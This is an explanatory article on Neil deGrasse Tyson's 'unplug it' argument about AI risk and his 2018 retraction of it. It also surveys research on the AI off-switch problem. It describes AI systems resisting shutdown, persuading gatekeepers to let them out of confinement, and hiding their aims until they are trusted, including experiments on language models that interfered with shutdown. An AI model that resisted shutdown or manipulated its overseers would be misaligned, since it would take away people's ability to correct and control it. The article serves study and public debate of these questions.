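# Neil deGrasse Tyson's "just unplug it" argument about AI risk

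## The argument as Tyson first made it, 2015 to early 2018

Neil deGrasse Tyson is an American astrophysicist and one of the best-known popularisers of science in the United States. In the mid-2010s he made the "unplug argument", which holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is no threat to humanity because people can always switch it off. Many others made it too, but few had as large an audience. He publicly withdrew the argument in February 2018.

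Tyson has directed the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York since 1996. In 2014 he presented the television series *Cosmos: A Spacetime Odyssey*, the successor to Carl Sagan's 1980 *Cosmos*. He also hosts *StarTalk*, a talk show about science and popular culture that began on radio in 2009 and reached the National Geographic Channel in April 2015. His research was on stars and the structure of the Milky Way, so he had no special authority on computers. Much of what he said about AI in these years was banter with a comedian present, but it reached far more people than most specialists do.

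### The warnings he was answering

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's slightly looser definition, which TweakTown quoted in an article on Tyson and Elon Musk, is an intellect far beyond human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions cover persuasion, long-term planning and programming as well as calculation. Some people fear a runaway, in which a system good enough at programming to improve itself uses each improvement to make the next one, until people can no longer outwit it.

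In 2014 this fear moved from specialist circles into the newspapers. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reported. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, paired the remark with Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy humanity. Both warnings rest on the intuition that a weaker intelligence fares badly when it meets a stronger one.

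Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that its makers were "summoning the demon". ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* includes the rest of the passage, which bears directly on the unplug argument. Musk was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but turns out to be wrong.

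Hawking and Musk signed an open letter of 11 January 2015 that urged society to consider AI's growing capabilities and to control the risks, according to World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, voiced similar concern in a question session on Reddit. Asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*, he said that he did not understand "why some people aren't concerned". *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (Sherman, 2015) quoted that line before turning to experts who were not concerned at all. None of these warnings was a call to stop work on AI. Gates and Musk discussed the subject again that spring, in an interview excerpted in CSER's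 *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), and wanted more research on safety. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy and "containing that energy safely is very difficult".

By then the unplug argument was a recognised position in the dispute. HuffPost sorted the opinions of well-known people into camps and described one group of experts as saying that people could prevent a robot apocalypse just by unplugging the robots.

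### What Tyson said

An early exchange comes from an episode of StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* about rocket accidents, which Tyson recorded in the weeks after an Antares supply rocket blew up on 28 October 2014. A listener asked whether quantum computers might lead to a robot uprising. Tyson's guest, the engineer and television presenter Bill Nye, replied that computers need electricity, and that for the time being "someone literally has to shovel the coal to keep the robots going".

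Tyson objected that the machines would control the power grid. "They're not going to wait for you to plug them in", he said, according to Raw Story's *Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson laugh off fears of robot uprising*, which identifies the speakers. Nye asked who would then shovel the coal. "They will!" said Tyson, adding that it was not odd for robots to need a source of energy, since people have to eat three times a day. He then sided with Nye anyway. The uprising did not sound "impending" to him, and a catastrophe that is always about to arrive seemed to him "the perfect setup for a cult".

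So Tyson knew the most obvious reply to the unplug argument from the beginning. His doubt in that episode was about the timing. "It is a long way off" and "we could stop it" are separate reasons for staying calm, but the speakers on *StarTalk* move from one to the other without remarking on it.

The fullest version went out on Sunday 22 March 2015, in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*. Tyson had interviewed Musk at SpaceX's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, where Musk told him that artificial superintelligence was "maybe something more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Musk described a system that reprograms itself to be smarter, day and night, on millions of computers. He said humans would then be like a pet Labrador, if they were lucky. Tyson played along with the idea that computers might breed the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones. Siegel (2015) credits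 that line to Tyson in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’*.

Musk's serious point was about what he called the machine's utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise. A machine told to maximise human happiness might kill the unhappy people and inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin.

Tyson discussed this in the studio with Nye and the comedian Chuck Nice. In *Sunday*, StarTalk's announcement of the episode, Simons (2015) had already told listeners that the three did not share Musk's fears. Nye went back to the coal and asked what happens if somebody unplugs the supercomputer. One speaker suggested that it would find a new source of energy or have its own nuclear reactor. The discussion then identified the failure in Nye's logic as "the assumption that it would let you unplug it". Motherboard's *Elon Musk on superintelligent robots* attributes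 this point to Tyson, as an account of what people like Musk worry about. Nye asked how the computer would have created the thing that kept people away from the plug, and said that this looked to him like "a solvable problem".

A little later, someone at the table stated the argument in its shortest form: "At some point, you just unplug the dude." StarTalk's transcript does not label the speakers, but the line comes right after "I kinda agree with you, Bill", so the speaker was not Nye. It was most likely Tyson, though it could have been Nice.

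The talk then turned to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which the computers that control two superpowers' nuclear arsenals join forces and nobody can cut them off, because they run on their own reactors. Someone in the studio replied that a nuclear power plant does not run itself, since people have to move the fuel and look after the waste. Another remark compared smart machines to the machines that took over physical labour, a change that "happened slowly and we're fine". SelfAwarePatterns' *Neil deGrasse Tyson interviews Elon Musk* (2015), one listener's account, described Tyson and Nye as not particularly worried, which seems fair. Tyson had stated the central objection accurately, but he apparently did not pursue it after Nye called it solvable.

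That spring Tyson also gave a different reason not to worry. In a short quotation in HuffPost's collection, he said that as long as people do not "program emotions into robots", they need not fear a takeover. SelfAwarePatterns' *Should we fear AI?*, a blog post of 6 April 2015, called this the only answer in the collection worth listening to and explained the reasoning behind it. The blogger argued that emotions are instincts that evolution built into animals, whereas an AI gets its motives from the people who program it, so a system without fear or ambition would have no reason to take over anything.

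This remark doesn't answer Musk's point. The happiness machine in his example has no feelings and no desire for power for its own sake. It does terrible harm because of the goal people gave it, and a reader made much the same point in a long comment under the post. The remark works better against the danger shown in films, where a machine comes to hate its makers, and the blogger suspected that Tyson and Nye had meant to dismiss only that.

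On 31 May 2016 the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris released "Thinking in Public", episode 37 of his podcast, with Tyson as the guest. The public notes of Making Sense (2016) list artificial intelligence among the topics but do not quote Tyson, and the full recording is available only to subscribers. Harris later described what he remembered Tyson telling him.

There is less to report from 2017. In February Tyson talked about AI with Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, for the Chicago radio station WBEZ. The occasion was a fictional podcast about grief and the digital traces of the dead, which has little to do with AI catastrophe (Polhemus, 2017, *Michael Littman Chats With Neil deGrasse Tyson About AI And Society*). In March StarTalk announced a rerun of the Musk episode, with an added conversation between Tyson and Nye about early space exploration (StarTalk,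 2017, *Friday, Revisit “The Future of Humanity, with Elon Musk*).

### The argument in five premises

Nobody in these conversations laid the argument out in steps. To get from "we can unplug it" to "it is no threat to humanity", it needs all of the following:

- The AI is a tool with no wishes of its own.
- People will notice in time that it is misbehaving.
- Someone can reach the off switch, which here means any way of stopping the system from running.
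- Someone will choose to use the switch.
- Switching the system off ends the danger.

Tyson came close to stating the first of these assumptions in his remark about emotions. He and Nye really argued only about whether anyone could reach the switch. Nye was confident, and Tyson raised objections before he relaxed. Tyson left the other assumptions unsaid, but the line about unplugging the dude, whoever spoke it, implies them. "At some point" implies that people will recognise the point when it comes. "You" implies a person with the authority and the will to act. "Just" makes it sound as though unplugging would do little harm and would end the problem. Motherboard's article on the episode raised doubts about both parts of that last assumption. It mentioned Stuxnet, a computer virus that spread far beyond the Iranian enrichment plants it targeted, and pointed out that people might have to pull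 the plug on computers "that we need".

If AI has no wishes, and if that guarantees that it does nothing its users would object to, nobody needs the switch. The remaining premises describe a fallback in case AI does have wishes. The fallback works only if people notice the trouble, reach the switch and choose to use it, and if using it ends the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Because the unplug argument includes the word "always", the chance of success must be much closer to certainty, for every dangerous system and on every occasion.

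Still, the argument is better than its jokey delivery suggests. Every computer needs power, however intelligent it is, and a large machine gets that power through equipment that people own, fuel and repair. Nye's coal shoveller is a crude illustration of a good point. A machine trying to outlast its operators would need mines, power stations and a grid, and a replacement for everyone who maintains them. Humans depend much less on computers. They lived without them for nearly all of their history, and Nye reckoned in 2015 that a fifth of the world's people still had no electricity. If a superintelligence took over Chicago, he asked, why would people in East Africa care? That question offers little reassurance to people in Chicago, but an existential risk has to threaten everybody, so it is reasonable to ask how the danger would spread.

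Past experience also gives the argument some support. People have always been able to stop their machines, by cutting off the fuel if nothing else worked, and they tend to be slow to trust new ones. A blogger at SelfAwarePatterns made this case in reply to his readers. He expected operators to ask an AI for its proposed solution before letting it act, and to keep the option of telling it to stop. He thought AIs would need a long track record before anyone relaxed those precautions.

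The hardest part of the case to answer is Nye's question about where the machine's defences would come from. Unless the builders put them in, the machine must at first have had none, and anybody with access could have turned it off then. Critics of the unplug argument therefore have to explain how the machine could acquire defences without somebody stepping in. But the argument also relies on people noticing what is happening during that time, and neither Nye nor Tyson explained how they would.

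## February 2018: Tyson withdraws the argument

Tyson withdrew the argument on stage on 13 February 2018, in the closing minutes of a public debate he was chairing. He said he had changed his mind because a machine would talk a person into giving it the means to defend itself. This answered Bill Nye's 2015 question about where a machine would get those means.

The American Museum of Natural History holds the Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate every year in honour of the science-fiction writer, and in February 2018 the subject was AI. The museum's transcript, *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), gives the date, and Quartz's *What we miss about AI when we're worried about killer robots*, a report from the following day, confirms it. Tyson's five guests were Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;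 John Giannandrea, who led search and AI at Google; Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system; and Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

The two academics on the panel, Wellman and Tegmark, thought superintelligence might well come and that people should prepare for it early, while the three panelists from industry thought it too remote to worry about. Tegmark said every debate of this kind split the same way, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make people understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it. Tyson said he had deliberately seated the academics on either side of the company people.

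Parts of the discussion bore on Tyson's old position. Greiner recalled that members of her first focus group had imagined a Terminator pushing a vacuum cleaner, and relaxed once they saw a Roomba. She said that if it gets "uppity", you just give it a whack, and that does work for a Roomba. One audience member asked whether an AI that learned emotions might decide that it disliked people. Tegmark answered that machines could be very dangerous without emotions, and gave the heat-seeking missile as an example. In 2015 Tyson had said that people need not fear robots as long as nobody programs emotions into them, but he did not defend that view in this discussion. Another audience member asked whether it would be murder to pull the plug on a sentient machine that had tried to kill you. Tegmark thought self-defence covered that case, but he found the wider question of what people owe to conscious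 machines very hard. The unplug argument depends on someone being willing to use the switch, and a person with moral doubts about doing so might hesitate.

After the last question, Tyson told the audience about an "epiphany" he had had two days earlier. He had said in public that he was "fearless" of AI, because he could unplug a system that got out of hand or, since this was America, shoot it. Then he heard Sam Harris put that comment to a guest on Harris's podcast. Tyson apologised for forgetting the guest's name. As Tyson remembered it, the guest described people who know that an AI is powerful and therefore keep it "in a box", away from the internet and the economy, and said, "It gets out of the box every time."

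Tyson had asked himself how that could happen. He answered that the AI would be smarter than he was and would understand what he felt, wanted and needed, so it could convince him to take it out. Nobody had to know beforehand what argument it would use.

### What Harris and Yudkowsky had said about him

The guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe. He appeared on episode 116 of Harris's podcast, then called *Waking Up*, which came out on 6 February 2018, a week before the debate. The transcript in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* includes the unplugging, the gun and the box, which leaves little doubt that this is the episode Tyson meant.

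Some people, such as the physicist David Deutsch, expect advanced AI to inherit human values, much as children do. Others think they could simply stop it, and Harris gave Tyson as an example. In Harris's paraphrase, Tyson said that if an AI "starts making too many paperclips", he would unplug it or take out a shotgun. The paperclips came from Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a highly competent machine with a goal that is worthless to everyone else.

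Deutsch's view took up so much of the next half-hour that Harris had to steer the conversation back to Tyson's. He said that anyone building a possible superintelligence ought to keep it in a box, disconnected from the internet and the financial markets. Yudkowsky replied that "humans are not secure software" and that a box would not save anybody from something significantly smarter than they were. He thought Tyson had failed to ask himself what he would do in the AI's position, shut in a box while a less intelligent creature outside pointed a gun at him. Yudkowsky said Tyson would try to understand the person with the gun rather than demand money and an internet connection, which would get him shot.

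So Yudkowsky answered the idea of shooting the machine as well as the idea of keeping it in a box. A gun is useful against a machine that reveals its plans, and a clever machine would hide them while the gun was pointed at it.

### The confinement argument

Confinement means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world, and the gatekeeper is the person who decides whether to let it out. Neither Yudkowsky nor Tyson set out the case against confinement in order, but it comes to this:

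1. People build a confined AI because they want something from it, so somebody has to read or hear what it produces.
2. What people read or hear can change what they do.
3. A mind much cleverer than the gatekeeper can find arguments that the gatekeeper has not foreseen.
4. Confinement therefore depends on the gatekeeper's judgement, however good the locks are.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. An AI that sends nothing out is safe but useless. Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

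Yudkowsky supported it by comparing systems that people understand with systems that they don't. In noughts and crosses, a person can work through every possible game and state with certainty what the opponent cannot do. Go is too large for that. The best human players could not predict the exact moves of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the human champion, because anyone who could would play as well as the program did. They could still reasonably expect it to win. Yudkowsky thought the human brain was much harder to survey than a Go board, because it follows all sorts of laws that nobody has yet worked out. He gave the example of someone from the Middle Ages who is shown the complete design of an air conditioner but does not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it uses physical laws they have never heard of. A gatekeeper might be equally unable to recognise a dangerous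 argument. Yudkowsky called this problem "cognitive uncontainability".

The argument also depends on the AI having some reason to manipulate people. Harris observed that newcomers find this idea absurd because it seems to project human vices onto a machine. Yudkowsky replied that deception helps with a great many goals, so an AI could deceive people without any love of deceiving. A con man, for example, may lie only to get money.

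The four steps show only that gatekeepers cannot be sure in advance that they will hold firm, not that they will give way. That is a real gap, but a safeguard that nobody can be sure will work cannot justify the "always" in the unplug argument.

### The chimpanzees and the banana

Tyson illustrated the point with a story. Some people want to get a chimpanzee into a room, but the chimpanzees suspect that something bad will happen there and agree to stay out. The people toss in a banana and catch a chimpanzee that goes in after it. The chimpanzees had not imagined that anyone would bring a banana. An AI that far above human intelligence, Tyson said, would see "a broader spectrum of solutions to problems" than people can imagine.

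Harris and Yudkowsky had used chimpanzees several times to illustrate gaps in intelligence, but the banana seems to be Tyson's own, and it is a good choice. The chimpanzees have correctly identified the danger and settled on a sensible rule, never to enter the room, but it fails because the people change the situation in a way the rule doesn't cover. The banana is also something the chimpanzees already want, so nobody has to overpower them. A gatekeeper who has resolved never to open the box is in much the same position.

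The comparison is weaker in other respects. The people in the story are free and control the room, the door and the supply of bananas, while a confined AI would have to lure its guards from inside using only its output. A human prisoner guarded by chimpanzees would be a closer parallel, and it is not obvious how often that prisoner would get out. Unlike chimpanzees, though, human gatekeepers can follow an argument, which gives a clever AI more ways to influence them. The story also illustrates only what might happen if an AI were as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond chimpanzees, and offers no evidence that any AI will be.

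### How much of the argument survives

"Every time" overstates the evidence. The phrase looks like Tyson's paraphrase, since Yudkowsky did not put it that way in the exchange about the box. Yudkowsky described two role-play games over internet chat. He played the AI in both, and a different sceptic from a mailing list played the gatekeeper in each. Both sceptics let him out. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so outsiders cannot judge the transcripts. Two games between people also could not establish a rule about machines.

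It might also help if the developers required several gatekeepers to agree before anyone opens the box. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and that three of them decide independently. Its chance of persuading all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That is a large improvement, but a useful system would get many opportunities, and it would need to succeed only once. Over a thousand attempts with the same odds, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

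The calculation also assumes that the three gatekeepers do not influence one another. An argument that convinces one person will often convince a colleague, and the first gatekeeper persuaded may try to persuade the others. Separating them would reduce that danger but also stop them from pointing out each other's mistakes. At the museum, Giannandrea had argued that billions of people who talk and cooperate are far more powerful than any single general AI. Wellman replied that people communicate slowly, through speech, while linked computers can exchange far more information. Giannandrea's point is probably strongest while the AI is still confined, because its keepers can take their time and consult as many advisers as they like.

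Another possibility is to restrict what comes out of the box. An AI that may answer only yes or no has little room for persuasion. The same is true of an AI that may produce only mathematical proofs, if an ordinary program checks them, because persuasion does not work on a program. But these restrictions would make the AI less useful. People would want a superintelligence for medicines, machines and plans, which require long and complicated answers. And if people carry out a design they do not understand, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, the AI has affected the outside world without anybody opening the box.

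This assumes that the developers choose to confine the system. Harris granted that only for the sake of discussion, and said he was not sure people would keep such a system off the internet.

Another difficulty with Tyson's account is that he had originally talked about a plug and a gun, but an argument about a box changed his mind. Confinement limits what a running AI can reach, and it fails when somebody opens the box. A power switch is a different safeguard, which stops the AI from running and fails when nobody uses it in time or when using it no longer helps. Someone could therefore accept the whole confinement argument and still believe, like Nye, that the plug would be within reach.

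The confinement argument does weaken the case for the switch, though less directly. An AI that can talk a gatekeeper into opening the box can presumably talk an operator into leaving the power on. That may even be easier, because the operator only has to do nothing, while the gatekeeper has to break a rule. An AI that behaves well while people are watching also gives them no reason to reach for the switch. And if it gets out and copies itself to other computers, cutting the power to the first one will not end the danger. The argument hardly addresses whether people could physically reach the plug, which Nye and Tyson had argued about in 2015.

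The operators could guard against persuasion by shutting the system down on a fixed schedule, or by giving the switch to someone who never communicates with the system. This countermeasure works better for a switch than for a box. The system would have to persuade other people instead, which could still work if those people had the authority to change the schedule.

### How far Tyson had changed his mind

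Tyson finished his story by agreeing that the AI gets out every time. He added, "Yes, we're all going to die," and then said "No," and the audience laughed.

Tyson had been joking all evening about machines killing everyone. According to Quartz, he began by showing a video in which one four-legged robot opens a door for another, and read out a viewer's comment, "We're all going to die!" He asked Greiner whether her Roomba had ever killed everyone. When Giannandrea speculated about a general AI that could build any machine, Tyson said, "That's when we all die." His last line returned to this joke, so the most natural reading of his "No" is that he was taking back the prediction that we all die, not the point about the box.

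The withdrawal deserves to be taken seriously because Tyson brought up his earlier statement unprompted, in front of a full house and five specialists, and explained in his own words why it no longer convinced him. He gave up a reason for confidence, but he did not say that superintelligence was likely or that it was an existential risk. Earlier that evening he had said his "deepest skepticism" about the usual predictions was that nobody understands consciousness well enough to assume that a clever computer will acquire it. Wellman and Tegmark both answered that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. Quartz's report criticized Tyson for drawing too many of his questions from science fiction and did not mention his change of mind.

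In StarTalk's *Westworld and the Future of AI, with James Marsden*, Tyson still called himself "mostly fearless of AI". But he also told Marsden, an actor who played a robot in the television series, that while people fear most scientific advances because they do not understand them, with AI "the more you understand it, the more you fear it". The interview probably took place after the museum debate, because it refers to the start of *Westworld*'s second season, which aired in April 2018. Tyson closed the episode by warning that if technology outpaces human wisdom, it could lead to extinction. Nobody in the programme proposed pulling the plug. The closest thing was a scripted line from Sophia, a humanoid robot, that a glass of water would be enough to defeat it. By then Tyson seems to have been uneasy about AI but not alarmed, and to have stopped relying on the off switch.

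Harris remembers a more decisive change. On 17 June 2026 his podcast, now called *Making Sense*, featured a conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, and StationLM's *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award* (2026) provides a machine transcript. After a listener asked what changes people's minds, Dawkins recalled that Tyson had once reproached him in public for stating his views without trying to win people over. Harris said that Tyson himself was an example of "a clear mind change". By Harris's account, Tyson had told him about ten years earlier, which fits their recorded conversation of 2016, that people could just unplug a dangerous AI, and Harris had been unable to persuade him otherwise. Tyson then heard an AI expert rebut the argument on Harris's podcast and publicly admitted that he had been wrong.

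Harris's account matches what Tyson said in 2018 only in outline. Harris thought Tyson had made the admission on his own podcast, saying "I was wrong" and calling the old idea "crazy". Tyson used neither expression at the museum. Harris also left out the box and the closing joke. Tyson may have repeated the story on *StarTalk* in stronger terms. Or Harris may have been remembering the museum debate, since the American Museum of Natural History released the audio through its own podcast.

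## Whether an advanced AI could be switched off

The idea of controlling thinking machines by cutting their power is almost as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity should feel greatly humbled. He did not say that this would work, and it would require knowing which moments were strategic. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the passage in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask how hard his suggestion would be to carry out.

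Nye and Tyson argued mostly about whether anyone could reach the plug. Researchers have studied an earlier premise of the argument far more, that an AI has no wishes of its own and so no reason to interfere with the switch.

### Whether a machine would have a reason to stay on

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to resist being switched off. He classed self-preservation as an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach some other goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he used the argument against roboticists who tell nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!"

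Omohundro's example was a robot whose only aim is to play good chess. It ranks its options by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An unplugged robot plays no chess, so any plan that makes unplugging less likely scores higher. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

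Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he complained that some people propose switching the machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador replied in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019). They argued that AI systems did not evolve and so can be intelligent without any drive to survive or dominate. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger who defended Tyson's remark about emotions had made a similar argument.

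Russell answered in an online exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, with a tiny mathematical model in which an agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Zador objected that attacking people is a poor plan in the real world because they retaliate. That is fair, but it concerns the method a machine would use to protect itself, and a quieter one would defeat the unplug argument just as well.

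LeCun was right that machines have no inborn drive to survive, but the instrumental-goal argument never assumed one. His replies about design are better. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also argued that nobody builds cars without brakes, that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add more safeguards as problems came up. Russell's counterexample was Facebook, which had set its software to maximise clicks and later had to change the goal. LeCun had already cited that change as evidence that people correct their mistakes. But Facebook's software could not resist the correction, and the dispute is about systems that might be able to.

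AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of getting an AI's goals right, while Russell would not when the stakes were existential. Their underlying disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable.

In a more recent objection, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and still be the wrong choice given everything else it values. An agent that also cares about what people want has a reason to stop when they urgently ask it to. The argument for existential risk also needs machines to resist shutdown even when staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. Thorstad argues that an agent can sometimes disobey people without being willing to go that far.

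The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. Mitchell answered that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start gathering the world's resources or making sure nobody can interfere. She is right about people, but they care about many things besides coffee. Her example supports Thorstad's condition but offers little reassurance about a machine that fails to meet it.

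Experiments on existing systems give mixed results. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an instruction not to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven newer models failed to comply with shutdown requests they could verify in only 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks, though no model complied in every scenario. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributed the resistance to confused instructions, because it vanished in three models once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. Critics replied that the instrumental-goal argument predicts that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish a task. They seem right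 about that, although the tendency is much less worrying if a clearer instruction removes it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, looked for conditions that would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is *u*. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether *u* is positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*u*], the average value of *u* given the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

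A rational human allows the action when *u* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring to the human is therefore worth E[max(*u*, 0)], the average of *u* with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action was a good idea.

If the robot gives the action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the bad case, so the robot defers. If the robot instead puts the probability of +10 at 0.99, the expected value is 9.7 for acting and 9.9 for deferring. The robot still defers, but it gains only 0.2 by doing so.

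That small margin disappears if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The last column below shows the result if the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, whatever the value of *u*.

| Robot's belief about *u* | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to a rational human | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
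| +10 with probability 0.99, otherwise −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.395 |

In the second row the robot now does better by acting. The human would usually stop a harmful action, which adds 0.01 × 20 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the value of deferring, but would sometimes block a good one, which subtracts 0.99 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.495. An error rate of about 2 per cent is enough to make acting the better choice. The uncertain robot in the first row would keep deferring until the human was wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

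In the paper's own model, people err less often when more is at stake, but the same trade-off between uncertainty and human error appears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. This is a problem for the unplug argument because a superintelligence might have good reason to consider every adult as poor a judge as the toddler.

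*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar result. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the 2016 simulations, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

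The game is also limited, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *u*. If the robot could learn about *u* in another way, it might disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses this limitation and adds that the reassuring result does not cover a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference.

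The game's most important assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't want this, so it could be very unsure what its owner would like and still have no reason to care. The game therefore describes a kind of machine that people might try to build, and provides no assurance about machines built in other ways.

### When the machine knows things the human does not

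The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows which version its deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The matching program is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. The new program crashes the old system, for −5, and the old program fails on the new system but does little damage, for −1.

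If the assistant always asks first, the woman's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and consults her only about the new one, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that has exactly her goals, and correctly models her as perfectly rational, still bypasses her half the time.

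If the AI could tell the human everything it had seen, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of it, can make the AI defer less often. A superintelligence would probably know a great deal that it could not explain to its operators in the time available.

The woman in the example loses nothing by this, and she would presumably approve of the policy if she understood it. But people want an off switch mainly in case they have built the AI wrongly. To an outside observer, an AI that bypasses its operators for their benefit looks much like one that bypasses them for some other purpose.

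*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes avoiding this by penalising any move that permanently removes future options. The paper proves that a small set of such built-in values is enough to make the AI accept shutdown in an adapted version of this game. The proof applies to an AI that has those values, and somebody still has to instil them. Thorstad discusses another design, in which developers train agents to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation, but Thorstad objects that it will also pass up any amount of good it could have done by staying on. Both designs show that resistance to shutdown is avoidable in principle, at least in simple settings. Developers would have to adopt them, though, and some might refuse because of the loss of performance.

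### Noticing in time

If an AI has a reason to resist being switched off, people need to find out while they can still stop it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, thought they would. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he asked in reply to Musk and Hawking, according to Scientific American. The magazine added that slow progress in AI left time to build in checks at each stage. The large language models of the 2020s have made that point much less reassuring.

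A capable system with bad aims would behave well at first, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about the gun. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of getting its way if it resists today and a 90 per cent chance if it waits until people rely on it and have stopped checking its work. It does better by waiting, and in the meantime it behaves as a safe system would.

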